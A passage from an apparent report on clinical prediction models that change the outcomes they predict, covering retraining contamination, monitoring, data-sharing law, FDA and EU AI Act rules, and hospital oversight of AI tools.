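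### How much damage retraining does

Vaid and colleagues used intensive-care data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate successful alerts. In their retraining test, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and applied it to the next. They changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if an alert had saved the patient, and retrained the model. After each retraining, they set the threshold to catch 90% of recorded deaths.

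In a study published in a medical journal in 2023, a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. In one test in the study's preprint, specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, even though alerts had saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560.

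The damage appears as false alarms because the researchers held sensitivity fixed. The patients whom alerts saved had high scores and no longer count as deaths. A larger share of the patients who still die have low scores, so the threshold has to fall further to catch 90% of them.

Successful alerts may not account for the whole loss. The simulation also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had predicted they would survive. If 10% of patients die, this creates about as many wrong labels as alerts that prevent 5% of correctly predicted deaths. Specificity also varied between periods. Without any interventions, it was 0.44 after the first retraining but averaged 0.60 across all retrainings, so the averages are a steadier guide. Average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when alerts prevented 5% of correctly predicted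 deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented 50%.

A model can also contaminate another model's training data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used one model to prevent kidney injury and later trained another to predict death. Kidney injury had preceded 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data. When the first model prevented half of the kidney injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A hospital would miss this effect if it checked only whether a model had contaminated the outcomes that the same model predicts.

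According to ACP Internist, the accompanying editorial noted that language models also deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on their own output. The same could happen to a note-writing model that a hospital trains on its records. If clinicians accept drafts without reading them, any errors in them become training examples. The hospital should therefore mark which text a model wrote and which text a clinician changed.

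Evidence from a real deployment is more reassuring, though limited. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, an early warning system, on its medical wards in October 2020. For a 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34.

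The researchers used these results to simulate retraining. In the simulation they considered closest to CHARTwatch's real performance, the model caught 70% of deteriorations and the alerts prevented 10% of those, as in the middle column of the ward example. Each retraining in that simulation changed AUC by less than 2%, but the changes accumulated.

The 10% depends on judgments about what would have happened without the alert, and 100 alerts is a small sample. If alerts had prevented deterioration in 10 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 17%. A small change in AUC also offers little reassurance, because false alarms can increase greatly without affecting it.

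### Accurate models that do harm

A model can harm patients even if nobody retrains it, and it may become more accurate while doing so. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital adopts a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

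In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. If the fast group doesn't receive radiotherapy, only 20 of them survive, so 20 more patients die. But the model's AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

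van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on who received treatment before and whom the model selects for it:

| Treatment before the model | Patients treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
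| Everybody | Those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. A new model that directs preventive treatment to people at high risk of a heart attack belongs in the first, where a falling AUC is a good sign. The proof assumes that the model separates patients into only two groups and that the mix of patients stays the same. A hospital can use the table to look for possible harm from a model it has already introduced, but the researchers do not recommend using it routinely to evaluate new models.

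They also prove that if a model's stated risks are correct both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either treatment did not change or the change made no difference to outcomes. A model that has helped patients should therefore look miscalibrated afterwards. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40% of the fast group would survive, and 20% did. The harm shows up in this gap but not in the AUC. If the hospital recalibrated the model to predict 20%, the gap would disappear and the decision to withhold radiotherapy would seem even better justified.

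### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What the hospital needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model unchanged | Evidence that it still works | Known errors remain |
| Drop affected cases | A record of which alerts changed care | Loses many high-risk patients |
| Model the treatment | Data on treatments and the reasons for them | Fails if nearly every flagged patient gets treatment |
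| Keep data from before the launch | Archived inputs and outcomes | The data go out of date |
| Record clinicians' expectations before the alert | A short question and time to answer it | The answers are only opinions |
| Withhold predictions from a random few | Ethical approval and software that hides alerts | Some patients may miss helpful care |

Leaving a model unchanged is reasonable if its performance is stable. Scotland has used a score called SPARRA since 2006 to predict emergency hospital admissions. The third version produced new scores every month for about ten years without an update to the model. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024), Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained a model for the fourth version on data up to May 2014 and tested it at five dates from 2015 to 2017. Its performance did not decline significantly.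 The scores still had to be recalculated regularly because patients' health changed.

The effect of dropping affected cases depends on which ones are dropped. Colacci and colleagues removed patients who had an alert and did not deteriorate, and suggest that this may reduce contamination. In the ward example where treatment saves 10%, this would remove 1,370 of the 2,000 flagged patients. The other 630 all deteriorated, so a retrained model could learn that patients like them always do. Its predicted risks would then be far too high, although it might still rank patients well.

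Dropping all 2,000 flagged patients avoids this distortion but removes 630 of the 930 recorded deteriorations. The hospital could drop fewer cases if it knew which alerts had changed care. Vaid and colleagues therefore urge hospitals to record when and how clinicians act on predictions. But in their simulations, dropping the cases where predictions had changed care did not fully restore performance. They also tried adding a field recording whether anyone had acted on an earlier prediction, but the models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

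A developer can instead model the treatment by estimating each patient's risk under usual care and under the extra care that follows an alert. This avoids some misleading conclusions. Adam and colleagues mention one from a model in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia. This can happen when doctors treat patients with asthma more intensively.

One method gives extra weight to flagged patients who did not receive the extra care. If clinicians leave 200 of the 2,000 flagged patients untreated and 70 of those deteriorate, each untreated patient represents ten flagged patients. The method then correctly estimates that 700 would deteriorate without treatment. But this works only if the untreated patients resemble the treated ones. If clinicians withheld treatment because those patients looked well, perhaps only 40 would deteriorate, and the estimate would be 400. The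 method also becomes less reliable as clinicians trust the model more, because fewer flagged patients go untreated and each represents more of the others.

Data from before the launch avoid these problems, since the model could not have influenced them. The hospital can include them in each retraining, as Adam and colleagues did in the better updates they tested. It can also collect more such data by running the model silently for some months before clinicians see any output. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent test of this kind for CHARTwatch. But old data cannot show how a new drug or a new group of patients has changed the risks. If the hospital has already used another model for the same condition, that model may also have influenced the older records.

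Clinicians' expectations can help identify which outcomes an alert might have changed. If a doctor already expected a patient to deteriorate and had started treatment, the alert probably made no difference. In the CHARTwatch survey, clinicians agreed with 30 alerts that they had not expected. If only those alerts changed care, the hospital could keep the other 70 cases for retraining. But some of the 34 alerts that clinicians disagreed with may still have led them to watch the patient more closely.

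The doctor should record her expectation before the alert appears, because afterwards she may believe that she expected the deterioration all along. The hospital could ask her during the morning round which patients she expects to deteriorate in the next two days. It should also ask about patients without an alert, or the question will reveal the model's output. Asking only on a random sample of wards or days would keep the extra work manageable.

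### Withholding predictions from a random few

The most direct way to learn what happens without alerts is to hide them for some randomly chosen patients. These patients receive usual care, so the model doesn't affect their outcomes, and the hospital can use those outcomes to both retrain and test the model.

In the ward example, hiding alerts for 5% of patients would affect 500 people. The model would flag about 100 of them, and 35 of those would deteriorate without treatment prompted by an alert. Hiding the alerts would lead to three or four extra deteriorations if such treatment prevents 10% of these cases, and 17 or 18 if it prevents 50%. In return, the hospital would observe about 50 deteriorations under usual care. If the model had flagged 35 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. That range is too wide to detect a modest decline, so the hospital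 would have to hide alerts for more patients or for longer.

Withholding alerts is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether they help, as was still the case after the later Nairobi trial. Once good evidence shows that alerts prevent deaths, a hospital that withholds them is knowingly giving some patients worse care to improve a model for others. Choosing those patients at random spreads the burden fairly, but they still get worse care.

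Hospitals can reduce the harm in several ways. If they cannot introduce a model everywhere at once, they can choose at random which wards get it first and use the others for comparison. They can withhold alerts only from patients who score just above the threshold, whom a missing alert would probably harm less, although this provides no data on those at highest risk. Someone can also read the most urgent hidden outputs and act on them. The model then influences those patients' outcomes, but the death in Nairobi after alerts that the clinician could not see shows why a hospital should accept this.

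Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomisation, because clinicians may lose trust in a model that treats similar patients differently. Their objection concerns software that deliberately varies its decisions, and it applies less to hiding an alert, since the clinician never sees a misleading prediction. Staff should still know that a patient without an alert is not necessarily safe.

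*Actions Have Consequences* goes further than withholding. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning yes or no predictions at random, before anyone trains a model, to test whether predictions change outcomes. In a hospital this could mean warning clinicians about patients chosen by the toss of a coin, which is much harder to justify. Their formula is still useful for estimating how many patients such a test needs:

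N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

N is the number of patients in each group, s is the sum of the two event rates, and d is the difference between them. Suppose a hospital hides alerts for half of its flagged patients. If 35% of patients deteriorate without an alert and 31.5% deteriorate with one, N is about 1,400. If alerts reduce the rate to 17.5%, N is 49. With groups of these sizes, the test would detect the difference about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly twice as many patients. A small effect could go undetected for years and still accumulate over repeated retraining.

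### Monitoring a model that changes outcomes

Hospitals usually monitor a model by comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model changes what happens, this comparison can raise a false alarm when care improves or miss a decline in the model. The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues examines this problem using a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Clinicians book an early follow-up appointment for some patients with a high predicted risk. If the appointments prevent readmissions, the model's positive predictive value appears too low. Its negative predictive value appears too high among patients without an appointment, because clinicians tend not to book one for lower-risk patients.

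The researchers simulated several ways to monitor the model. All used a control chart that adds up the differences between expected and observed results and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A chart that ignored the effect of follow-up appointments was the fastest to detect some declines in performance and among the slowest to detect others.

They also compared three standards for a good model: average predictive values, predictive values in chosen subgroups, and whether stated risks were too extreme in any subgroup. Charts based on the third standard detected declines most reliably, but they are harder to interpret because an alarm may come from a small group for which the model was never well calibrated.

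Assigning follow-up appointments at random sped up detection only in some simulations. It helped when the decline affected patients with an appointment, because randomisation gave more patients one, but it slowed detection when the decline affected patients without one. It made little difference for charts based on the third standard. A hospital may therefore not need to randomise care just to monitor a model, as long as its records contain the factors that influenced both clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes.

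Another option is to monitor only patients who received usual care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, show that overall error rates are misleading in this group, because its composition changes as clinicians come to trust the model. They recommend comparing predicted and observed risk among patients with similar predictions. An invented example shows the difference:

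| Untreated patients | First year: events / patients | Second year: events / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 10% | 80 / 800 (10%) | 80 / 800 (10%) |
| Predicted risk 40% | 80 / 200 (40%) | 20 / 50 (40%) |
| All | 160 / 1,000 (16%) | 100 / 850 (11.8%) |

The overall event rate falls because clinicians now treat more of the high-risk patients, but the model is as accurate as before in each row. If 30 of the 50 high-risk patients had deteriorated in the second year, the hospital would have reason to suspect that the model underestimated their risk.

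This comparison works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, clinicians' decisions to treat do not depend on other signs of how ill the patient is, but they often do. If clinicians leave the healthier-looking patients untreated, perhaps only 30% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% will deteriorate. The hospital can still detect a change from that 30%, as long as clinicians keep choosing whom to treat in the same way. If they start relying on a new blood test, the rate may change even though the model has not.

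An alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than automatic retraining. The hospital needs to check whether the model's inputs have changed, whether clinicians now treat different patients, and whether treatment has improved. It should track how often flagged and unflagged patients receive each treatment, since a fall in recorded events has a different explanation if treatment has not changed.

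Monitoring a model's predictions also cannot show whether using the model helps patients. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the model. A weaker alternative is to compare outcomes before and after the launch, ideally also tracking wards that never used the model. The CHARTwatch evaluation used this design, with 13,649 general-medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to comparison units, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

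Few hospitals can afford a new trial for every update. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) sets out conditions under which data from an earlier randomised trial can give an estimate, or at least a range, for the effect of a new version of a model. The estimate should be most useful when the old and new versions give the same output for most patients. A hospital that runs a trial should therefore save every prediction, including those it does not show to clinicians, so that it can later see where a new version's output would have differed.

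## Permission to use the data and to change the model

In the head scan example, the hospital has confirmed that the program missed a bleed. It now wants to use the man's scan for teaching and perhaps send it to the manufacturer to help improve the program. Privacy and research law govern use of the scan, while medical-device law governs changes to the program, so a hospital may have permission for one and not the other. The rules below come from the US federal government and the European Union, but US states and EU countries add their own.

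### Quality improvement or research

In the United States, a review of missed bleeds can be quality improvement or research, depending on its purpose. The Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people in research, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A hospital that re-reads its missed bleeds to teach its own radiologists is improving quality, but it is doing research if it re-reads the same scans to establish how often AI programs miss thin bleeds in hospitals generally.

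HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also treats quality improvement and research differently. A hospital may use identifiable records for "health care operations" without asking patients. These operations include quality improvement, as long as the main aim is not to produce generalizable knowledge. For research, the hospital normally needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board, unless it first removes the details that identify patients.

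| Use of corrections | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the resident that she was right | Quality improvement | It improves care in this hospital |
| Lowering the alert threshold after counting the extra false alarms | Quality improvement | The hospital is adjusting its own practice |
| Hiding alerts from a random 5% of patients to learn whether alerts work | Research | Patients receive different care to answer a general question |
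| Helping a manufacturer build a better product for other hospitals | Usually not quality improvement | Most of the benefit falls outside the hospital |

The federal Office for Human Research Protections advises that a plan to publish does not by itself turn a quality project into research. Random assignment does not by itself make a project research either, and hospitals have randomised the wording of reminder letters as quality improvement. But a project's purpose can change. If a radiologist has collected two years of misses for teaching and then decides to compare three manufacturers' programs, she needs a new decision about whether the project is research before she starts the comparison. Someone other than the project's leader should make that decision and write down the reasons.

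Testing an unreleased version of a program may also count as a clinical investigation of a device. The FDA has its own requirements for ethics review of such investigations, whoever funds them.

### What a vendor may do with the corrections

A vendor that handles identifiable records on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" under HIPAA, and its contract with the hospital limits how it may use them. The vendor can use the scan with the missed bleed to investigate a fault at that hospital. Having the scan on its servers does not by itself permit the vendor to use it in identifiable form to develop a product for other customers.

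The vendor may remove the identifiers from the hospital's data and keep the data for its own purposes only if the contract allows it. Once the identifiers are properly removed, HIPAA no longer restricts how the vendor uses the data, so a single sentence in the contract can determine who controls the hospital's corrections.

Removing identifiers can also make a correction less useful. HIPAA's "safe harbor" method requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names and any date more exact than the year. A correction record needs the order of events, so the hospital should replace dates with intervals, such as "report 12 minutes after the output" and "second scan one day later". It also has to check free-text comments for names. Software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a head CT scan unless someone first removes the surface of the face from the images.

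HIPAA has two alternatives. An expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Or the hospital can share a "limited data set", which keeps dates but not names, if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify patients. This data can be shared only for research, public health or health care operations. Kukhareva and colleagues warn that current methods of removing identifiers are imperfect, and that AI makes it easier to infer sensitive facts from supposedly anonymous records.

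In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a hospital to have a legal basis for using personal data. Because health data are sensitive, the hospital must also meet one of the exceptions in Article 9, which include managing health care, ensuring the quality and safety of care and devices, and scientific research. National law partly determines which exception covers a review of AI errors. If the hospital replaces patients' names with codes but keeps the key, the GDPR still applies to the data.

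A vendor that only follows the hospital's instructions is a "processor" under the GDPR. If it decides to use the corrections to improve its own product, it becomes a "controller" for that use and needs its own legal basis. A clinician's name and overrides are also personal data, so the hospital has to justify recording them and tell the clinician how it will use them.

From March 2029, the European Health Data Space will give developers another route to most kinds of health data. Under Regulation (EU) 2025/327, developers will be able to apply to a public body for a permit to train and test algorithms, including those in medical devices, on health records inside a secure computing environment. Patients will be able to opt out.

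### Who gains, and what patients know

The hospital pays for adjudication, but the manufacturer can sell the improved model to all its customers, so the confirmed corrections might be worth far more to the manufacturer than they cost the hospital. The hospital can ask for something in return, such as the improved version at no extra cost and a report on how well it works on the hospital's own patients.

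HIPAA generally forbids a hospital to sell identifiable records without patients' authorisation. Payment need not be in cash, so accepting a discount in return for such records could count as a sale.

In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a patient sued over records that the University of Chicago had shared with Google for research on predictive models. The records omitted names but included dates and free-text notes, and the university received a licence to use the resulting models. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2023 because the patient had not shown that the sharing harmed him. The court did not decide whether a hospital may accept such a licence in exchange for records.

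US patients learn little about how hospitals use their records to review AI errors. A hospital's privacy notice mentions "health care operations" in general terms, and few readers would guess that the phrase covers such reviews. Patients can ask the hospital not to use their records this way, but the hospital can usually refuse. EU hospitals must tell patients why they use personal data and who receives it, and patients can object to some uses.

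A hospital can do more than the US minimum at little cost. It can list the programs it uses on its website, state which manufacturers receive corrections, and let patients opt out of sharing their data with those manufacturers. If many people from one group opt out, the next version of a program may work less well for that group, so the hospital should track opt-outs by group.

If the man opts out after the manufacturer has trained a model on his scan, deleting the scan keeps it out of later versions but does not remove its effect on the current one. The hospital and manufacturer should therefore record which scans went into which version, and tell patients about this limit in advance.

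### Why pooling has not closed the loop

One hospital rarely has enough cases to test a model on a small group of patients. If ten hospitals each contribute 20 cases of bleeding from such a group and a new version of the model finds 180 of the 200, the plausible range for its sensitivity is 85–93%. At the same detection rate, one hospital's 20 cases would give a range of 70–97%. The narrower range assumes that the model works about equally well in all ten hospitals.

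Pooling can also show whether a fault is local. If nine hospitals find that a program detects thin bleeds well and the tenth does not, the tenth should check its scanners and data feed before asking the manufacturer to retrain the program.

The United States already has large pools of patient records. Kukhareva and colleagues studied 23 national networks, which range from fewer than 1 million patients to more than 200 million. They consider the networks most useful for rare outcomes and for comparisons across populations. They found 34 papers describing models built with these networks. In the text they count four models as deployed or tested prospectively in real care, but in their table they mark six as deployed, which is still only about one in six.

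These networks give researchers data but seldom return anything a hospital can use to correct a model. The summary of each network's data lists clinical records, insurance claims, surveys and genomics, but no model outputs or overrides. A researcher might see that a patient had a bleed, but not that a program missed it. Many networks also lack images, which are needed to retrain a program that reads head scans.

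Information is also lost when hospitals' records are combined in one database. Hospitals that joined a national COVID-19 database first converted their records into one of four common formats. The database stores everything in one of these, OMOP, so records in the other formats had to be converted again. Each conversion can lose detail when a local code has no exact equivalent. Americans have no universal patient identifier, so someone treated at two hospitals may appear as two people, with a missed bleed in one record and its later diagnosis in the other.

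Bringing a national model back into hospitals is just as hard. Each hospital has to adapt the model to its own patients and build it into its record system, and many hospitals lack the staff to do so. The most ambitious model on the list, which Epic trained on events from more than 16 billion patient encounters, performed well across 78 prediction tasks but had not been deployed.

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting model updates, so the records stay where they are. This eases some privacy concerns, but the hospitals still have to agree on definitions and technical standards. Hospitals that use the same program could instead pool only their confirmed corrections, each with the program's version, its output and the reference standard used to settle the case. This narrower pool might be more useful for correcting errors.

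### The US predetermined change control plan

Even with permission to use every scan, the hospital cannot change a locked commercial program. The manufacturer can, but a significant change normally needs a new FDA application unless a predetermined change control plan already covers it. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024, reissued August 2025), sets out what such a plan should contain. As the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, FDA guidance is not legally binding, although manufacturers usually follow it. The table shows the plan's three parts for an invented update of the head scan program.

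| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, how often they may happen, and whether every hospital gets the same version | Retrain once a year to find more subdural bleeds 2 to 5 mm thick; same version everywhere |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release | Scans from ten hospitals, with three neuroradiologists deciding who was right; sensitivity for thin bleeds must rise and specificity must stay above 94% |
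| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls the risks | More false alarms could slow radiologists down; the specificity limit controls this |

If the retrained program finds more thin bleeds and meets every target, the manufacturer can release it without a new application, but not if specificity falls to 90%. In a department that does 800 head scans a month, about 680 of them clear, that fall would raise monthly false alarms from about 41 to 68.

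A plan cannot cover a change to the device's intended use. The FDA authorised the program to alert radiologists. If the manufacturer wanted it to sign off clear scans so that no radiologist had to read them, that would be a new intended use and would need a new application, however accurate the program had become.

The plan permits the manufacturer to change the product but does not oblige it to, and it does not give the hospital the right to retrain the product. Few devices have a plan, so before collecting corrections for a manufacturer, a hospital should ask whether the product has one, whether the plan covers the errors the hospital is seeing, and whether the protocol allows labels from hospitals. If the manufacturer cannot use the corrections, the hospital may still want them for teaching and for setting its own threshold.

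### Decision support outside device review

Some clinical software needs no FDA authorisation, because a 2016 law excluded it from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion has four conditions, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment (Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the full wording).
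- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software (Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*).

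The head scan program fails the first condition. A reminder that a patient with heart failure might benefit from an SGLT2 inhibitor could meet all four conditions if it shows the test results and the guideline on which the advice is based.

The FDA used to treat software that gave a single recommendation as a medical device. Under its 2026 guidance, it will use "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January, according to Chen's *FDA's 2026 CDS Guidance Redefined the Boundary* (2026).

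The FDA's position on urgent predictions is less clear. The National Law Review reports that the FDA no longer automatically treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. But AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* describes an FDA example in which software that estimates future heart risk from established data can be exempt, while software that predicts an imminent event is a device. So a hospital should not assume that a sepsis alert is exempt.

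Exemption matters for the feedback loop because the FDA does not review later changes to exempt software either. The vendor can change it without warning unless the contract requires one. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation. Hospitals used the model as decision support without FDA clearance, so only their own checks could have caught this.

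The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices based on generative AI, such as language models. It published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October 2026, as TechTarget reported in *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds to the duties in medical-device law. A medical device that contains AI is "high-risk" under the Act if a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, must assess it. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, here the hospital, which uses it.

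Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The experiments on automation bias suggest that awareness alone will not reduce it much, so a hospital should also measure how many wrong outputs its clinicians accept.

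Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, if a false alert has led a doctor to write "sepsis" in the chart, the system may use that diagnosis as evidence when it next assesses the patient. It is less clear whether the article covers a locked model that its manufacturer retrains once a year on such records. The contamination is the same, so a hospital should ask about it in both cases.

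Article 43 of the Act resembles the American change control plan. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and described in its first assessment do not require a new one under the Act. Medical-device law still applies to those changes. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by fine-tuning a purchased program on its own corrections, can become the provider under Article 25, with all the provider's duties.

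After installation, Article 26 also requires hospitals to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for many corrections, because a missed cancer may take longer to discover. The hospital should choose a period that matches the disease, such as two years for missed lung cancers, and be ready to justify it under the GDPR, which does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer than they need.

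Medical-device law and the AI Act overlap, but manufacturers can combine much of the paperwork, and one notified body can assess a device under both. The Act also limits double reporting. If a device's AI harms a patient, the manufacturer reports it under medical-device law, and it reports only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, under the AI Act.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave hospitals more time to prepare by postponing the Act's high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer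 apply to them directly. Hospitals should check the status of that proposal before they plan their compliance around the 2028 date.

The United Kingdom may follow the American approach to updates. A national commission has recommended predetermined change control plans, as well as contracts that clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and health care providers, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*.

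### The hospital's own arrangements

A hospital cannot tell from regulatory approval whether a program works on its own patients. TechTarget reports that among 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA, researchers found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Much of the checking therefore falls to hospitals, and many are poorly prepared for it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which some centres had thorough procedures, while others left decisions about models to one person, with no consistent requirements for evaluation.

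Published accounts of AI projects are a poor guide to how much oversight hospitals provide. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how projects involve clinical staff, found that reports were inconsistent and selective, and often left it unclear how long the involvement lasted. A paper submitted soon after a launch cannot describe what clinicians did a year later. If a paper does not mention continuing oversight, there may have been none, or the researchers may have left it out. Finding out requires asking the hospital when it last reviewed the model, who attended, and what they changed.

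The hospital first needs an inventory of its AI models, because nobody can oversee a model they do not know about. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses, about a third of them developed in-house. Others came with its record system or imaging tools, and new features can arrive with them too, without a separate purchase.

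For each model, the inventory should give the version, purpose, intended patients, and whether the model can write in the record or only make suggestions. It should also list the equipment and data the model depends on. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast screening program that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine, although the program itself had not changed. If the inventory had linked the program to the machine, the engineers could have warned the program's owner before the update.

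Every model should have a named owner, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends. The owner should be someone who can answer for the model's use in the department, such as a senior radiologist for the head scan program, and should have a deputy to cover holidays. The owner reads the corrections, decides which need adjudication, and contacts the manufacturer.

A separate body should be able to stop the model, because the model's owner may have championed its purchase. Mount Sinai has an independent assurance lab that tests higher-risk tools before use, monitors them afterwards and advises the governance team. A committee that meets monthly cannot respond in time to a dangerous fault, so an on-call manager should be able to switch the model off at once, without the vendor's consent. The committee can then decide whether it stays off. The department also needs a plan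 for working without the model.

Clinicians will stop sending corrections if nobody answers. The hospital can publish deadlines, and the following might be a reasonable start:

| Correction | First answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The error could seriously harm other patients now | Within an hour | Same day: keep, restrict or switch off |
| The same error keeps returning | Three working days | 30 days |
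| One minor error | Automatic receipt | Next monthly review |

The hospital should tell the clinician what happened to her correction, even if it decided to change nothing. The committee should also see how many corrections are overdue, since a growing backlog may mean that the owner has too little time.

Serious errors also need a formal report. If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death, US hospitals must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Staff may not think of a missed flag as a device problem, so the hospital's incident form should ask whether an AI program was involved and which version was running. Exempt decision support is not a device, but the hospital should still send the vendor a report and ask other users whether they have seen the same fault.

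Many of these arrangements depend on the vendor, so the hospital should negotiate them before signing the contract. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that purchasing decisions cover data access, software versions, update policies and responsibility after an adverse event. The contract could require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of a new version and provide its test results for each patient group. It could also let the hospital delay the update or return to the old version. Urgent security repairs would need a shorter notice period. The hospital should also have access to every output and score, including those below the alert threshold, and the contract should state whether the vendor may train on the hospital's corrections.

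All this takes staff time. Suppose each new tool needs 20 hours of checks and each tool in use needs four hours of monitoring a month. With 12 new tools a month and 70 existing ones, Inova would need 520 hours a month, or more than three full-time staff. If it kept adding 12 tools a month, it would have about 214 after a year, and monitoring alone would take more than 850 hours a month.

Both health systems hope that shared software will reduce this work. Inova helped the company Signal 1 develop a platform that combines the inventory, approvals and monitoring. Inova's chief data and AI officer told TechTarget that the platform's standard sets of measures cover about 95% of what is needed to monitor a typical tool. Nobody has independently tested this estimate, which comes from a development partner. Mount Sinai was only six weeks into its own trial of whether the platform can match its existing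 assurance process with less work.

Software can count overrides and draw charts, but clinicians have to decide which outputs were wrong. The legal scholar Nicholson Price warns that rushed clinicians have little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded hospitals, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He proposes giving them clear, limited roles, with training and support. For the head scan program, the hospital might ask radiologists only to flag errors, and give one of them half a day a week, free of other duties, to decide which flags are correct. If it cannot spare that half-day, it should reconsider whether it has the staff to run the program.

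## Who answers for an error

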